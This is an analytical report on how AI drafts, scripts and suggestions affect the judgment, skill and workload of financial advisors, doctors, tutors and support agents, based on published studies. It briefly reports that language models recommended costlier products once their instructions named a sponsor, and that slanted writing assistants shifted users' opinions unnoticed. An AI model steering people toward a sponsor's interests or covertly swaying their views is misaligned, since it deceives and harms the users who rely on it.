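Convincing citations can make physicians more accurate overall while also leading them to abandon more right answers. If every one of CORA's answers had come with a convincing citation, and physicians had always behaved as they did when they thought a citation supported the answer, they would have corrected about 131 of their 171 mistakes and abandoned about 31 of their 48 right answers, a net gain of 100. If no citation had ever convinced them, they would have corrected about 58 mistakes and abandoned about 4 right answers, a net gain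 of 54. Anyone measuring only accuracy would call convincing citations an improvement, because they would almost double the net gain, even though physicians would abandon about eight times as many right answers. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the citations caused the difference, but the same arithmetic applies whenever the AI is right much more often than it is wrong.

When an advisor abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one, there are reasons to treat the error as worse than others, although an average weights them all equally. The client would have received good advice without the software, and the advisor, who was supposed to stop the error, knew enough to do so. Such errors are also likely to come in batches, because a platform that serves 11,000 advisors can give many of them the same wrong explanation on the same bad day for the markets, whereas advisors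 working alone make different mistakes with different clients.

Better models will make the problem harder to measure. CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight. If it had been wrong in one in a hundred, an experiment of the same size would have contained about seven wrong answers, and the physician's own answer would have been right in perhaps four of those cases, too few to estimate relative self-reliance. Chanda and colleagues therefore want evaluations to report results separately for the cases where the AI is wrong. This would change current practice, since a review they cite of 519 studies of language models in healthcare found that more than 95% used accuracy as their main measure.

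## Can a script with no errors in it still change the advisor's judgment?

A script with no errors can still change the advisor's judgment, at least in experiments. When doctors edited AI drafts, their replies resembled the drafts more than the replies they wrote unaided. People who wrote with a slanted AI assistant ended up with opinions closer to the assistant's. One large hospital trial found no change in what doctors recorded, but its method could easily have missed a change.

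Suppose the advisor opens a script before calling the client with $300,000. According to the script, her money is in cash, inflation is reducing its value, and three bond funds match her recorded risk tolerance. All of this is true, but reading it may still lead the advisor to give different advice than they would have given without the script.

A script with no errors can still change the advisor's judgment through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An advisor who would have left the client's money in cash might instead just replace the suggested funds with safer ones. The script can also narrow the options the advisor considers. An advisor comparing three funds may not think of a savings account or of paying off a loan. The advisor may also leave out a question they would otherwise have asked, such as when the client plans to buy her next house.

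These effects overlap, and the experiments do not fully separate them. They are also harder to detect than the factual errors advisors miss, because a supervisor who checks every sentence of the script will find nothing wrong. Measuring them requires comparing advisors who saw a script with advisors who did not.

### Replies that start from a draft

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that made this comparison with six radiation oncologists. The language model GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. The six doctors first answered the patients as they normally would. In a second stage, they edited GPT-4's draft replies until they considered them fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 cases in each stage.

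The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two physicians who had not written any replies sorted the content into ten categories. The content of the edited drafts differed from that of the doctors' own replies (p < 0.0001), but not detectably from that of the unedited drafts (p = 0.81).

Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts more often contained general education, advice on managing symptoms at home and a plan in case things got worse. They less often told the patient to come in for an examination or described what the doctor would do next. This is the closest evidence available on what a script leaves out. A patient whose doctor would have written two lines asking her to come in could instead get a page of sound advice on looking after herself.

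Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the model to express their own, as intended. Some of the similarity can be explained without a change in judgment, because a doctor might leave in a harmless paragraph about skin care just to avoid the effort of deleting it. The missing instructions are harder to explain this way, because a doctor who wanted to see the patient needed to add only one sentence.

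The study was small, involved no real patients, and had every doctor write unaided before editing drafts. Some of the drafts also contained errors. In 11 of 156 ratings, the doctors judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. The effect may also be weaker in practice, since clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts they were offered.

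### Options to consider and options to avoid

Many scripts offer several suggestions, which seems to leave more room for the advisor's judgment than a single answer does. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must keep deciding how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For each case, the AI system found 100 similar past patients and estimated the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressors.

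Each physician treated four to six difficult written cases, choosing from 14 to 16 plans per case. One group saw the single plan with the lowest estimated risk. Another saw two or three low-risk plans labelled as options to consider, and a third saw one to three high-risk plans labelled as options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had already rated all the plans without seeing the AI's output, so the researchers could classify the advice in each case as good or poor.

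| Share of decisions in which physicians chose a plan on the AI's list | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Options to consider, all cases | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Options to consider, good advice | 29.7% | 57.2% |
| Options to consider, poor advice | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| Options to avoid, all cases | 10.2% | 4.6% |
| Options to avoid, good advice | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Options to avoid, poor advice | 15.5% | 4.1% |

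Physicians shifted toward the plans the AI listed as options to consider, whether those plans were good or poor, and the two shifts did not differ significantly in size. Hardly any unaided physicians chose the plans on the poor lists, but more than a sixth did once the AI had listed them. Leaving the best treatment off a list is a kind of error, but a physician could not have found it by checking the entries one by one.

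Listing options to avoid had a smaller effect, mainly because physicians rarely chose those options anyway. The overall drop could be due to chance. But when the list warned against a treatment the experts rated highly, the share of physicians who chose it fell by nearly three-quarters, a statistically significant drop.

The list of options to consider moved more than a fifth of decisions onto the listed plans, but the average quality of the decisions barely changed. Physicians who saw the list chose one of the experts' top-rated plans 47.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. A hospital that measured only quality would conclude that the list had no effect.

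Physicians shown a single recommendation also chose the recommended plan more often, 26.8% of the time compared with 8.0% unaided. Surprisingly, they chose a top-rated plan in 56.3% of decisions, when following the AI every time would have given only 31.8%. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a plan one step away from it, for example with the same fluids but a different decision on vasopressors. These neighbouring plans were far more likely to be top-rated than plans further away.

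So an anchor can help, as long as the advisor moves away from it in the right direction. One physician in the study wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", while some who saw several options were frustrated by conflicting suggestions. But the single recommendation significantly outperformed only the options to avoid, and its lead over unaided decisions could be due to chance.

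These were experienced specialists working on cases chosen for their difficulty, where the AI was known to be weak, so the result does not establish that financial advisors should get one suggestion instead of several. But it is evidence against the assumption that a multiple-choice list, like those Morgan Stanley planned for its advisors, does not affect their judgment. An advisor choosing among three suggested investments may feel free to choose and still not consider a fourth.

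### Writing with a slanted assistant

A script could also change what the advisor believes. The evidence comes from members of the public writing about social and political questions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. As they wrote, some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad. The slant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

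To find the reason, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written with such an assistant, showing each a replay of their session, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The suggestions appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds, and people often use such pauses to work out what to say next. Writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and began deciding whether they agreed with the AI's. If they agreed, they kept the suggestion and added examples from their own lives, which made it feel like theirs.

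One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health, explaining, "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" A script without errors could mislead an advisor in the same way, with the advisor accepting each point because it is true and never asking whether they would have chosen it. Most of the participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or change any suggestion.

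In the session data, the odds that a topic appeared in someone's post were about four times higher if the assistant had suggested it. The odds were still 1.65 times higher when counting only words the writers had typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the person had already written, so someone writing about addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, and both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

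A live prompt also appears during a pause in the conversation, so the advisor evaluates it instead of forming their own next thought. Unlike these writers, the advisor cannot delete what they have already said.

The newest experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, repeated the finding on other issues, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes moved towards the AI's position even among people who used none of its text. Participants tended not to notice that the suggestions were biased or that their views had changed. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand and telling others afterwards made no difference.

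If reading a suggestion is enough to change someone's mind, a firm cannot assume that a script the advisor declined had no effect. The log would list the script as rejected, but the advice the client heard might still reflect it.

The effect on professionals is probably smaller. An advisor knows more about bonds than most people know about the effects of social media, and has a particular client in mind. The researchers also slanted the assistants in these experiments on purpose. Mor Naaman of Cornell University took part in all three studies, and *Reactive Writers* reuses the 2023 data, so the finding still needs independent confirmation. But some financial advice is a matter of opinion, such as whether an annuity is worth its cost or whether a falling market will soon recover, and an advisor may read scripts on such questions every working day.

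AI can also change a writer's meaning without any deliberate slant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which extensive use of a language model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. In a separate test on essays from 2021, the models significantly altered the meaning even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. An advisor who writes "Do not invest this money until you have bought the house" and asks the software to tidy it up may get back a milder sentence, which the client could read as permission.

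### A trial that found no change

The best evidence against these worries comes from two busy hospitals in western China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment. The trial included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, about two-thirds of whom were randomly assigned to use PreA. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and the consultations that followed lasted 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used the chatbot.

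Tao and colleagues, who knew of the oncology study, checked whether PreA had influenced the specialists in the same way. They took a random sample of 876 clinical notes and trained a program to tell those on PreA patients from the rest. It did little better than guessing (an F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, of 0.57; P = 0.81). Separate comparisons of history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatments also found no significant differences. Tao and colleagues call these results "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not directly adopt what the AI wrote.

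This result is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the reports. The researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone, whereas an advisor who receives a drafted reply can send it with one click. The result does not show whether the reports influenced the specialists' thinking, because the program looked for features that set PreA notes apart as a group, across 24 medical disciplines. If one report steered a doctor towards asthma and another steered a different doctor towards gallstones, their notes would share no such feature. The separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatments covered only how many the doctor recorded, so they would not have detected a doctor replacing one diagnosis with another.

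A better test would compare how often doctors' diagnoses match the AI's when they have seen its diagnosis and when they have not. Cusacovich and colleagues used this comparison in Madrid to separate errors that doctors adopted from the AI from errors that both made independently. Tao and colleagues could not do this because patients in the comparison group never used the chatbot and so had no report to match. Among patients who did use it, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with the report in 66.7% of the sampled cases. The two rarely disagreed, and in the remaining cases the specialist had recorded nothing to compare. The agreement could mean that PreA influenced the doctors or that it was usually right.

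The specialists thought the reports affected their decisions. Of the 111, 72 called PreA useful or very useful for decision-making, and 63 of those 72 named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. Still, the trial shows that AI can prepare a professional for a conversation without obviously changing what they record. This is somewhat reassuring about talking points, which advisors also read quickly and put into their own words.

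### When many advisors share one script

If many advisors use the same script, it also makes them more alike. In the oncology study, the doctors barely agreed with one another on the content of their unaided replies, with an average kappa of 0.10 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). When they edited drafts, the average rose to 0.52.

Chen and colleagues reasonably count consistency among the possible benefits. Unaided physicians in the sepsis experiment chose an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient, and those plans were unlikely to all be right. But when advisors become more alike, they are also more likely to make the same mistake, which makes a second opinion less useful.

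As an illustration, suppose two advisors each give wrong advice 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. Now suppose both read the same script, which is wrong 10% of the time, and each passes on its error 65% of the time, close to the rate at which physicians missed faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' study. If neither makes any other mistakes, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 4% of cases.

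With the script, each advisor is wrong in 6.5% of cases instead of 10%. But a client who gets a second opinion because she doubts the first is worse protected. When the first advisor is wrong, an independent second advisor would be right 90% of the time, but one who has read the same script would be right only 35% of the time. The client will probably take the advisors' agreement as confirmation, although both may be repeating the same script.

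The effect is larger across a whole firm. If advisors made errors independently, about 100 of 1,000 would get any given question wrong. If they shared a script, all of them would get nine out of ten questions right, but about 650 would give the same wrong answer to the tenth.

The 1% figure for advisors working without AI is too low, because some questions are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined three large collections of human judgments and found that three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The 4% figure may also be too low, because it assumes that each advisor has a separate chance of catching the script's error, and some errors are hard for anyone to spot. If both advisors missed exactly the same errors, both would be wrong in 6.5% of cases.

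The same paper has evidence that shared information matters more than shared training. Among 1,894 forecasters, those who had received the same training made no more errors in common than those with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so the cause is uncertain. But the result suggests that two advisors with the same qualification can still check each other reasonably well, though they may not if they use the same talking points.

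*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that if different AI models share the same biases, switching providers does not restore the variety of opinion. Review within a firm has a similar weakness when a supervisor reads the AI brief before checking the recommendation it prompted. If the brief for the client with $300,000 leaves out her next house, the supervisor may not ask about it either. A colleague who looked at her file before reading the brief would be more likely to notice the omission.

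## Do advisors learn or lose skill, and do clients gain?

AI assistance helps inexperienced workers most, and in one large trial it also helped the students they taught. The most skilled workers gain little, and in two studies of customer service the quality of their work fell. It is still unclear whether people who work with AI lose the ability to work without it. One study of doctors found a loss, a later one found no lasting change, and neither could isolate the cause. In daily use, AI saves far less time than an advisor would need to take on three times as many clients.

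### Customer support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions in text chats that took about 40 minutes each. During chats, an assistant built on the language model GPT-3 gave them suggested replies and links to technical documents, which they could use, edit or ignore. Its makers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

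The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to train the agents. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how agents' work changed after they got the assistant with changes over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. Managers decided which agents got it first, so this was not a randomized trial, but several other methods of analysis gave similar results.

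Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. Their chats became nearly four minutes shorter, and they handled more of them at once. On average, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction barely changed. The least skilled fifth of agents gained the most, resolving 36% more issues per hour. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

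The most skilled fifth of agents resolved no more issues per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. This makes sense if the assistant mainly passes on the best agents' habits, since they already have those habits. Yet they followed more of its suggestions over time, as the other agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted them or let them give an adequate answer with less effort. Their decline could eventually hurt novices too, because the assistant learns from the best agents' chats.

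The assistant sometimes crashed, so the researchers could test whether agents had learned from it or only relied on it. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. Agents with one month of use were hardly faster, but after three months the difference was clear. The gain appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

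This is the best evidence that people can learn from live prompts, but it has weaknesses. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Agents seem to have sped up more during outages than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%), which is odd if its suggestions save time and may mean the chats during outages were easier. The researchers also had no record of whether individual chats ended in a solution, so they couldn't tell whether agents who stayed fast without the assistant were still solving customers' problems. And agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, so those who followed it most may simply have been keener to learn.

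If following suggestions does teach people, advisory firms face a tradeoff, because a junior advisor might learn most by using the scripts as written but would also pass on more of the scripts' errors to clients.

### Tutors and their students

Tutor CoPilot gives live prompts to tutors who teach children mathematics by text chat. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or choose a different teaching strategy. To build it, Stanford researchers recorded experienced teachers thinking aloud about how they respond to mistakes, and used the recordings to guide a language model.

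*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of an AI tool for tutors, with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in a school district in the southern United States. The students were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level the previous spring. The tutors were paid professionals who had worked at their company for about two years on average. For seven weeks, 388 tutors had access to the tool and 395 did not.

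Students had to pass a short test at the end of each lesson before moving on. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't. For students of the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, matching the rate for students of better-rated tutors who didn't have the tool. The effect was smaller for higher-rated tutors. The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, while by one estimate, coaching a teacher costs $4,800 or more.

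The tool also changed what tutors said. Wang and colleagues trained software to classify the tutors' messages by teaching strategy. Tutors with access to the tool asked students about 10% more often to explain their reasoning, and used less generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" Only about 3% of all tutor messages asked for an explanation, so the 10% relative increase amounts to roughly three extra messages in a thousand. This increase may have contributed to the higher pass rate, but the trial tested the whole tool, not any single strategy.

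Students' end-of-year test scores did not improve significantly in the trial, and students did not rate the tutors or sessions any higher. The test scores are weak evidence either way, because the trial lasted less than two months and students changed tutors from session to session, so the same child might have had some tutors with the tool and some without it.

Wang and colleagues didn't switch the tool off to see what the tutors had learned, and they leave the question of how well novices retain these skills to future work. Until someone answers it, the trial supports giving inexperienced tutors live help but not replacing their training with it.

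The result only partly applies to finance. The tutors got guidance based on expert teaching, and a test at the end of the session showed whether it had worked. A junior financial advisor could surely benefit from a prompt to ask what the client needs the money for. But no test at the end of the call would show whether the advice was good, so the advisor and the software's makers couldn't learn as quickly which prompts help.

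### Better ratings, same problems

Clients may like the service better without being better off. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a randomized experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, with staff who handle returns, refunds and late deliveries by chat. An AI assistant suggested to some of them what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Those agents finished chats sooner and got higher ratings, and again the weaker ones gained most. But the assistant had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same issue within three days.

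A firm would count the assistant as a success based on ratings, but would see no effect if it looked only at repeat contacts. Both measures matter to a retailer, since customers value a quick and pleasant answer. In financial advice, repeat contacts matter far more, but the result may take years to appear.

Customers also said less when agents used the assistant. It helped agents only in the opening stage of a chat, but those agents took a larger part in the conversation to the end, and their customers wrote shorter and simpler messages, sent fewer pictures and more often just agreed. This is efficient for a refund, because the retailer already has the order on file, but an advisor depends more on what the client volunteers. If the client with $300,000 mostly says "yes" and "okay" to a well-prepared advisor, she may never mention that she plans to buy a house in the spring. Nobody seems to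 have tested whether talking points have this effect on clients.

### Doctors who work without the AI again

Deskilling is the loss of ability to do a task unaided after doing it with automated help. The most direct evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots in the video, and in randomized trials it has helped doctors find more adenomas.

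Four centres in Poland began using such software routinely in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the unassisted procedures from before and after the change. According to Sánchez, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

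It is much less certain that the AI caused the fall. The study compares two periods, and other changes between them, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could have lowered detection. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so it cannot show whether detection was falling anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might reduce" unassisted detection.

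In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published a follow-up from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It covers 13 doctors who did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

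| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Their rate afterwards looks better than at the start, but mainly because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the last phase. Almost none of this apparent improvement remains once the analysis adjusts for differences between doctors. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

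That conclusion is a little too firm. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did at most 25 procedures each in the last phase, too few to show whether their skill had changed. The inexperienced doctors also had about a year and a half more practice by then, which should have improved their detection, so the lack of any gain could hide a small loss. Like the Polish study, this one had no group that worked without AI throughout.

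The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to looking less might carry that habit over to the next patient and lose it some weeks after the software is gone. Lost knowledge would presumably take longer to recover.

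A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years with or without AI, so the study has the same problem as the Polish one, except that here it could make AI's effect look better than it is.

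For financial advisors, the colonoscopy studies mainly show that deskilling is possible and worth measuring, because spotting a growth on a video is a different skill from working out what a client needs. The closest parallel is probably relying on software to list the gaps in a client's affairs. Hospitals could detect a decline because their doctors still did some procedures without AI. A firm that supplies talking points for every call has no unaided calls to examine, so its advisors could lose skill for years before an outage revealed it.

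Advisors' unaided skill still matters even if the software is always there, because firms expect them to catch its errors, and that takes much the same knowledge as doing the work unaided. Managers could reasonably dismiss that skill if advisors only had to deliver the scripts.

### Why short experiments cannot show long-run effects

Most experiments on AI advice last a single session, so they show how people treat an unfamiliar tool but not whether that changes with use. An advisor who checks every line in the first week may stop by the sixth month because the scripts are nearly always fine. Another may learn which mistakes the software tends to make and check better than at the start.

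Longer trials often don't address the problem either. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials in which an algorithm assisted people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring four effects. To illustrate them with invented percentages, suppose a firm randomly divides its advisors into four groups and tests them all on the same day, six months later.

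| Previous six months | On the test day | Share who give good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No scripts | No script | 70% |
| No scripts | Script | 80% |
| Scripts | Script | 76% |
| Scripts | No script | 64% |

The immediate effect compares advisors using a script for the first time with advisors who have never had one, here a gain of 10 percentage points (80 − 70). The habituation effect compares advisors who have used scripts for six months with first-time users, here a loss of 4 points (76 − 80). The global effect is the sum of these two (10 − 4 = 6 points) and compares advisors who always have scripts with advisors who never do. The skilling effect compares advisors who have just lost their scripts with advisors who never had any, here a loss of 6 points (64 − 70). A negative skilling effect means the advisors have lost skill.

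A single-sitting experiment would show only the 10-point gain. A six-month trial comparing the first and third groups would correctly show a 6-point gain, but it would not show that the benefit was shrinking or that advisors were getting worse at working without the scripts.

Many trials use another design, in which each person gets AI help with a randomly chosen share of their cases. This works well in a short experiment, such as the one with live prompts in Madrid. Over months it can overstate the software's benefit, because the unassisted cases now come from people who have got used to help, and the more skill they have lost, the larger the measured gain. In the example, the firm would compare roughly 76% with roughly 64% and report a gain of up to 12 points, twice the real one.

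Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning people to have the tool throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. Firms could do part of this cheaply, since many already introduce software office by office and would only need to randomize the order. It is harder to persuade managers to take scripts away, but that is the only part of the design that measures skill. Outages in the customer support study came close to this by accident. The Norwegian study removed AI deliberately but had no group that never used it.

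The design assumes that the software stays the same during the trial, but companies now update their language models every few months. It also assumes that one advisor's use of scripts doesn't affect another's decisions, which is doubtful in an office where colleagues talk.

### How much time drafts save

Whether advisors have time to check scripts depends partly on how much time scripts save. The best figures come from AI-drafted replies to patients. Researchers at New York University observed more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians started from the AI's draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. The median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds from scratch, a saving of about 7%.

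Clinicians also had to look at the drafts they rejected. A saving of 24 seconds on 19.4% of messages averages less than 5 seconds across all messages. If a clinician spent just 6 seconds glancing at each of the other drafts, that would cancel the saving. This calculation is rough, because it treats medians as averages and because clinicians probably used drafts for easier messages. But it fits the researchers' finding that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that many clinicians in live pilots nevertheless felt less burdened. A firm that only asks its advisors whether scripts save time may therefore get too favourable an answer.

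Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis, presented in July 2026, that helps explain why clinicians reject so many drafts. Dartmouth researchers compared AI-written replies with doctors' own, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The AI's replies were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

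Drafts of this kind save typing, but the hard part of this reply was working out the one short question the physician needed to ask. Editing the draft would not have produced that question, because it had to come from the physician's own thinking about the patient.

The Dartmouth team measured how much editing a draft would need but has not yet measured how long the editing takes. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors had to change less than 30% of it, and says that one needing 75% changed may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. When the researchers adapted the AI to the way individual physicians write, accuracy improved by 33% and editing fell by 26%. However, physicians may find it harder to read a draft critically when it is in their own style, so less editing does not necessarily mean better replies.

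### Three times as many clients

Firms plan to take back some of the time that AI saves their advisors. Vince Lumia, head of client segments in Morgan Stanley's wealth division, thinks AI may let advisors serve three times as many clients, according to Shaw (2026), in *Morgan Stanley's Vince Lumia*. He also accepts that AI could one day be the main source of advice for the "mass affluent", people who are well off but not rich.

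Suppose an advisor works 1,800 hours a year and has 100 clients, an average of 18 hours per client. Two of those hours go to review, which means checking what the software wrote and considering whether it suits the client. With 300 clients and the same total hours, each client gets six hours. If review shrinks in proportion, it falls to 40 minutes per client a year.

To keep review at two hours, the advisor would have to fit everything else into four hours per client instead of 16. This includes meetings, calls, preparation and paperwork, and it would have to take 75% less time. In general, if an advisor takes on *k* times as many clients and review makes up a share *r* of the time now spent on each, all other work has to shrink by

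(1 − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

To triple their caseload without working longer hours, advisors would have to cut the time they spend per client on work other than review by 74% if review takes a tenth of their time now, and by 83% if it takes a fifth. If review takes more than a third, they couldn't triple their caseload even by eliminating all other work.

The savings measured so far are far too small to triple an advisor's caseload. If AI cut all of the advisor's other work by 7%, as drafts did for the replies in the New York study, the advisor could still give about 107 clients two hours of review each. The 15% gain measured in customer support would allow about 115. Makers and users of scripting software report far larger savings, but on single tasks. If preparing for a meeting takes five minutes instead of 45, as one Merrill advisor roughly described, four meetings a year save 2 hours and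 40 minutes per client, while tripling the caseload requires saving 12 hours per client.

The limit comes partly from the time advisors spend with clients. Advisors in the Morningstar survey spent 53% of their week on client-facing work, or about 9.5 of the 18 hours in this example. If software did everything else, including the review, an advisor could serve just under twice as many clients. To serve three times as many, the advisor would also have to spend over a third less time with each client.

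There is still a good argument for larger caseloads. Many people have no advisor, and 200 of them might gain more from six hours a year than the first 100 clients would lose by going from 18 hours to six. Clients with simple finances may not need more than six hours, and an advisor could also divide the time unequally or pass work to an assistant. But a firm that makes this argument is accepting less advisor time per client, so it can't also promise that a human will check each client's scripts as carefully as before.

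Review may need to take longer than it does now. Advisors normally think through an email's contents as they write it, so when they receive a finished draft, they have to do that thinking separately. Software that monitors every account also flags more issues per client than an advisor would find alone. If review rose from two hours to three, the time for everything else would have to fall by 81%.

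In the Alibaba experiment, agents handled several chats at once. When the top fifth used the assistant, they spent more time away from each chat in its later stages and replied more slowly, more customers came straight back with the same problem, and the agents' ratings fell. These agents used and trusted the assistant less than other agents did, so Ni and colleagues doubt that they relied on it too much. They think instead that the assistant disrupted the way these agents worked and drew their attention to other chats. A financial advisor rarely talks to two clients at once, but one with 300 clients and a queue of drafts to approve would have to switch between clients in much the same way.

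## Whose interests does the script serve?

A script serves the client only as far as the firm has made client benefit part of the system's objective, which is what its makers built or trained it to increase. In experiments, most language models recommended a much more expensive product once their instructions mentioned a sponsor. In one criminal case, a software company took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to shape the prompts that doctors saw. No public evidence shows a similar bias in scripts for financial advisors, but outsiders have little means of checking. Advisors had conflicts of interest long before this software, so it is fair to judge scripts by whether they reduce or worsen those conflicts.

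### A simple ranking rule

Software that suggests a next best action has to decide which suggestion goes at the top of the advisor's list. A simple way is to give each action a score:

score = chance the client accepts × (*w* × client benefit + firm revenue)

Benefit and revenue are measured in dollars, and *w* is the weight on a dollar of client benefit. The system ignores the client's benefit if *w* is 0 and counts a dollar for the client as much as a dollar for the firm if *w* is 1.

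In an invented example with two actions, action A has a 30% chance of acceptance and earns the client $400 and the firm $50. Action B has a 20% chance of acceptance, costs the client $100 and earns the firm $600. A scores 0.3 × (400*w* + 50) = 120*w* + 15, and B scores 0.2 × (−100*w* + 600) = 120 − 20*w*.

| *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 120 | B |
| 0.5 | 75 | 110 | B |
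| 0.75 | 105 | 105 | Tie |
| 1 | 135 | 100 | A |

The system recommends B unless *w* exceeds 0.75. A system that values the client's dollar at 70 cents would therefore still recommend B, which leaves the client worse off. Across 1,000 clients, recommending B instead of A would cost the clients $140,000 and bring the firm an extra $105,000.

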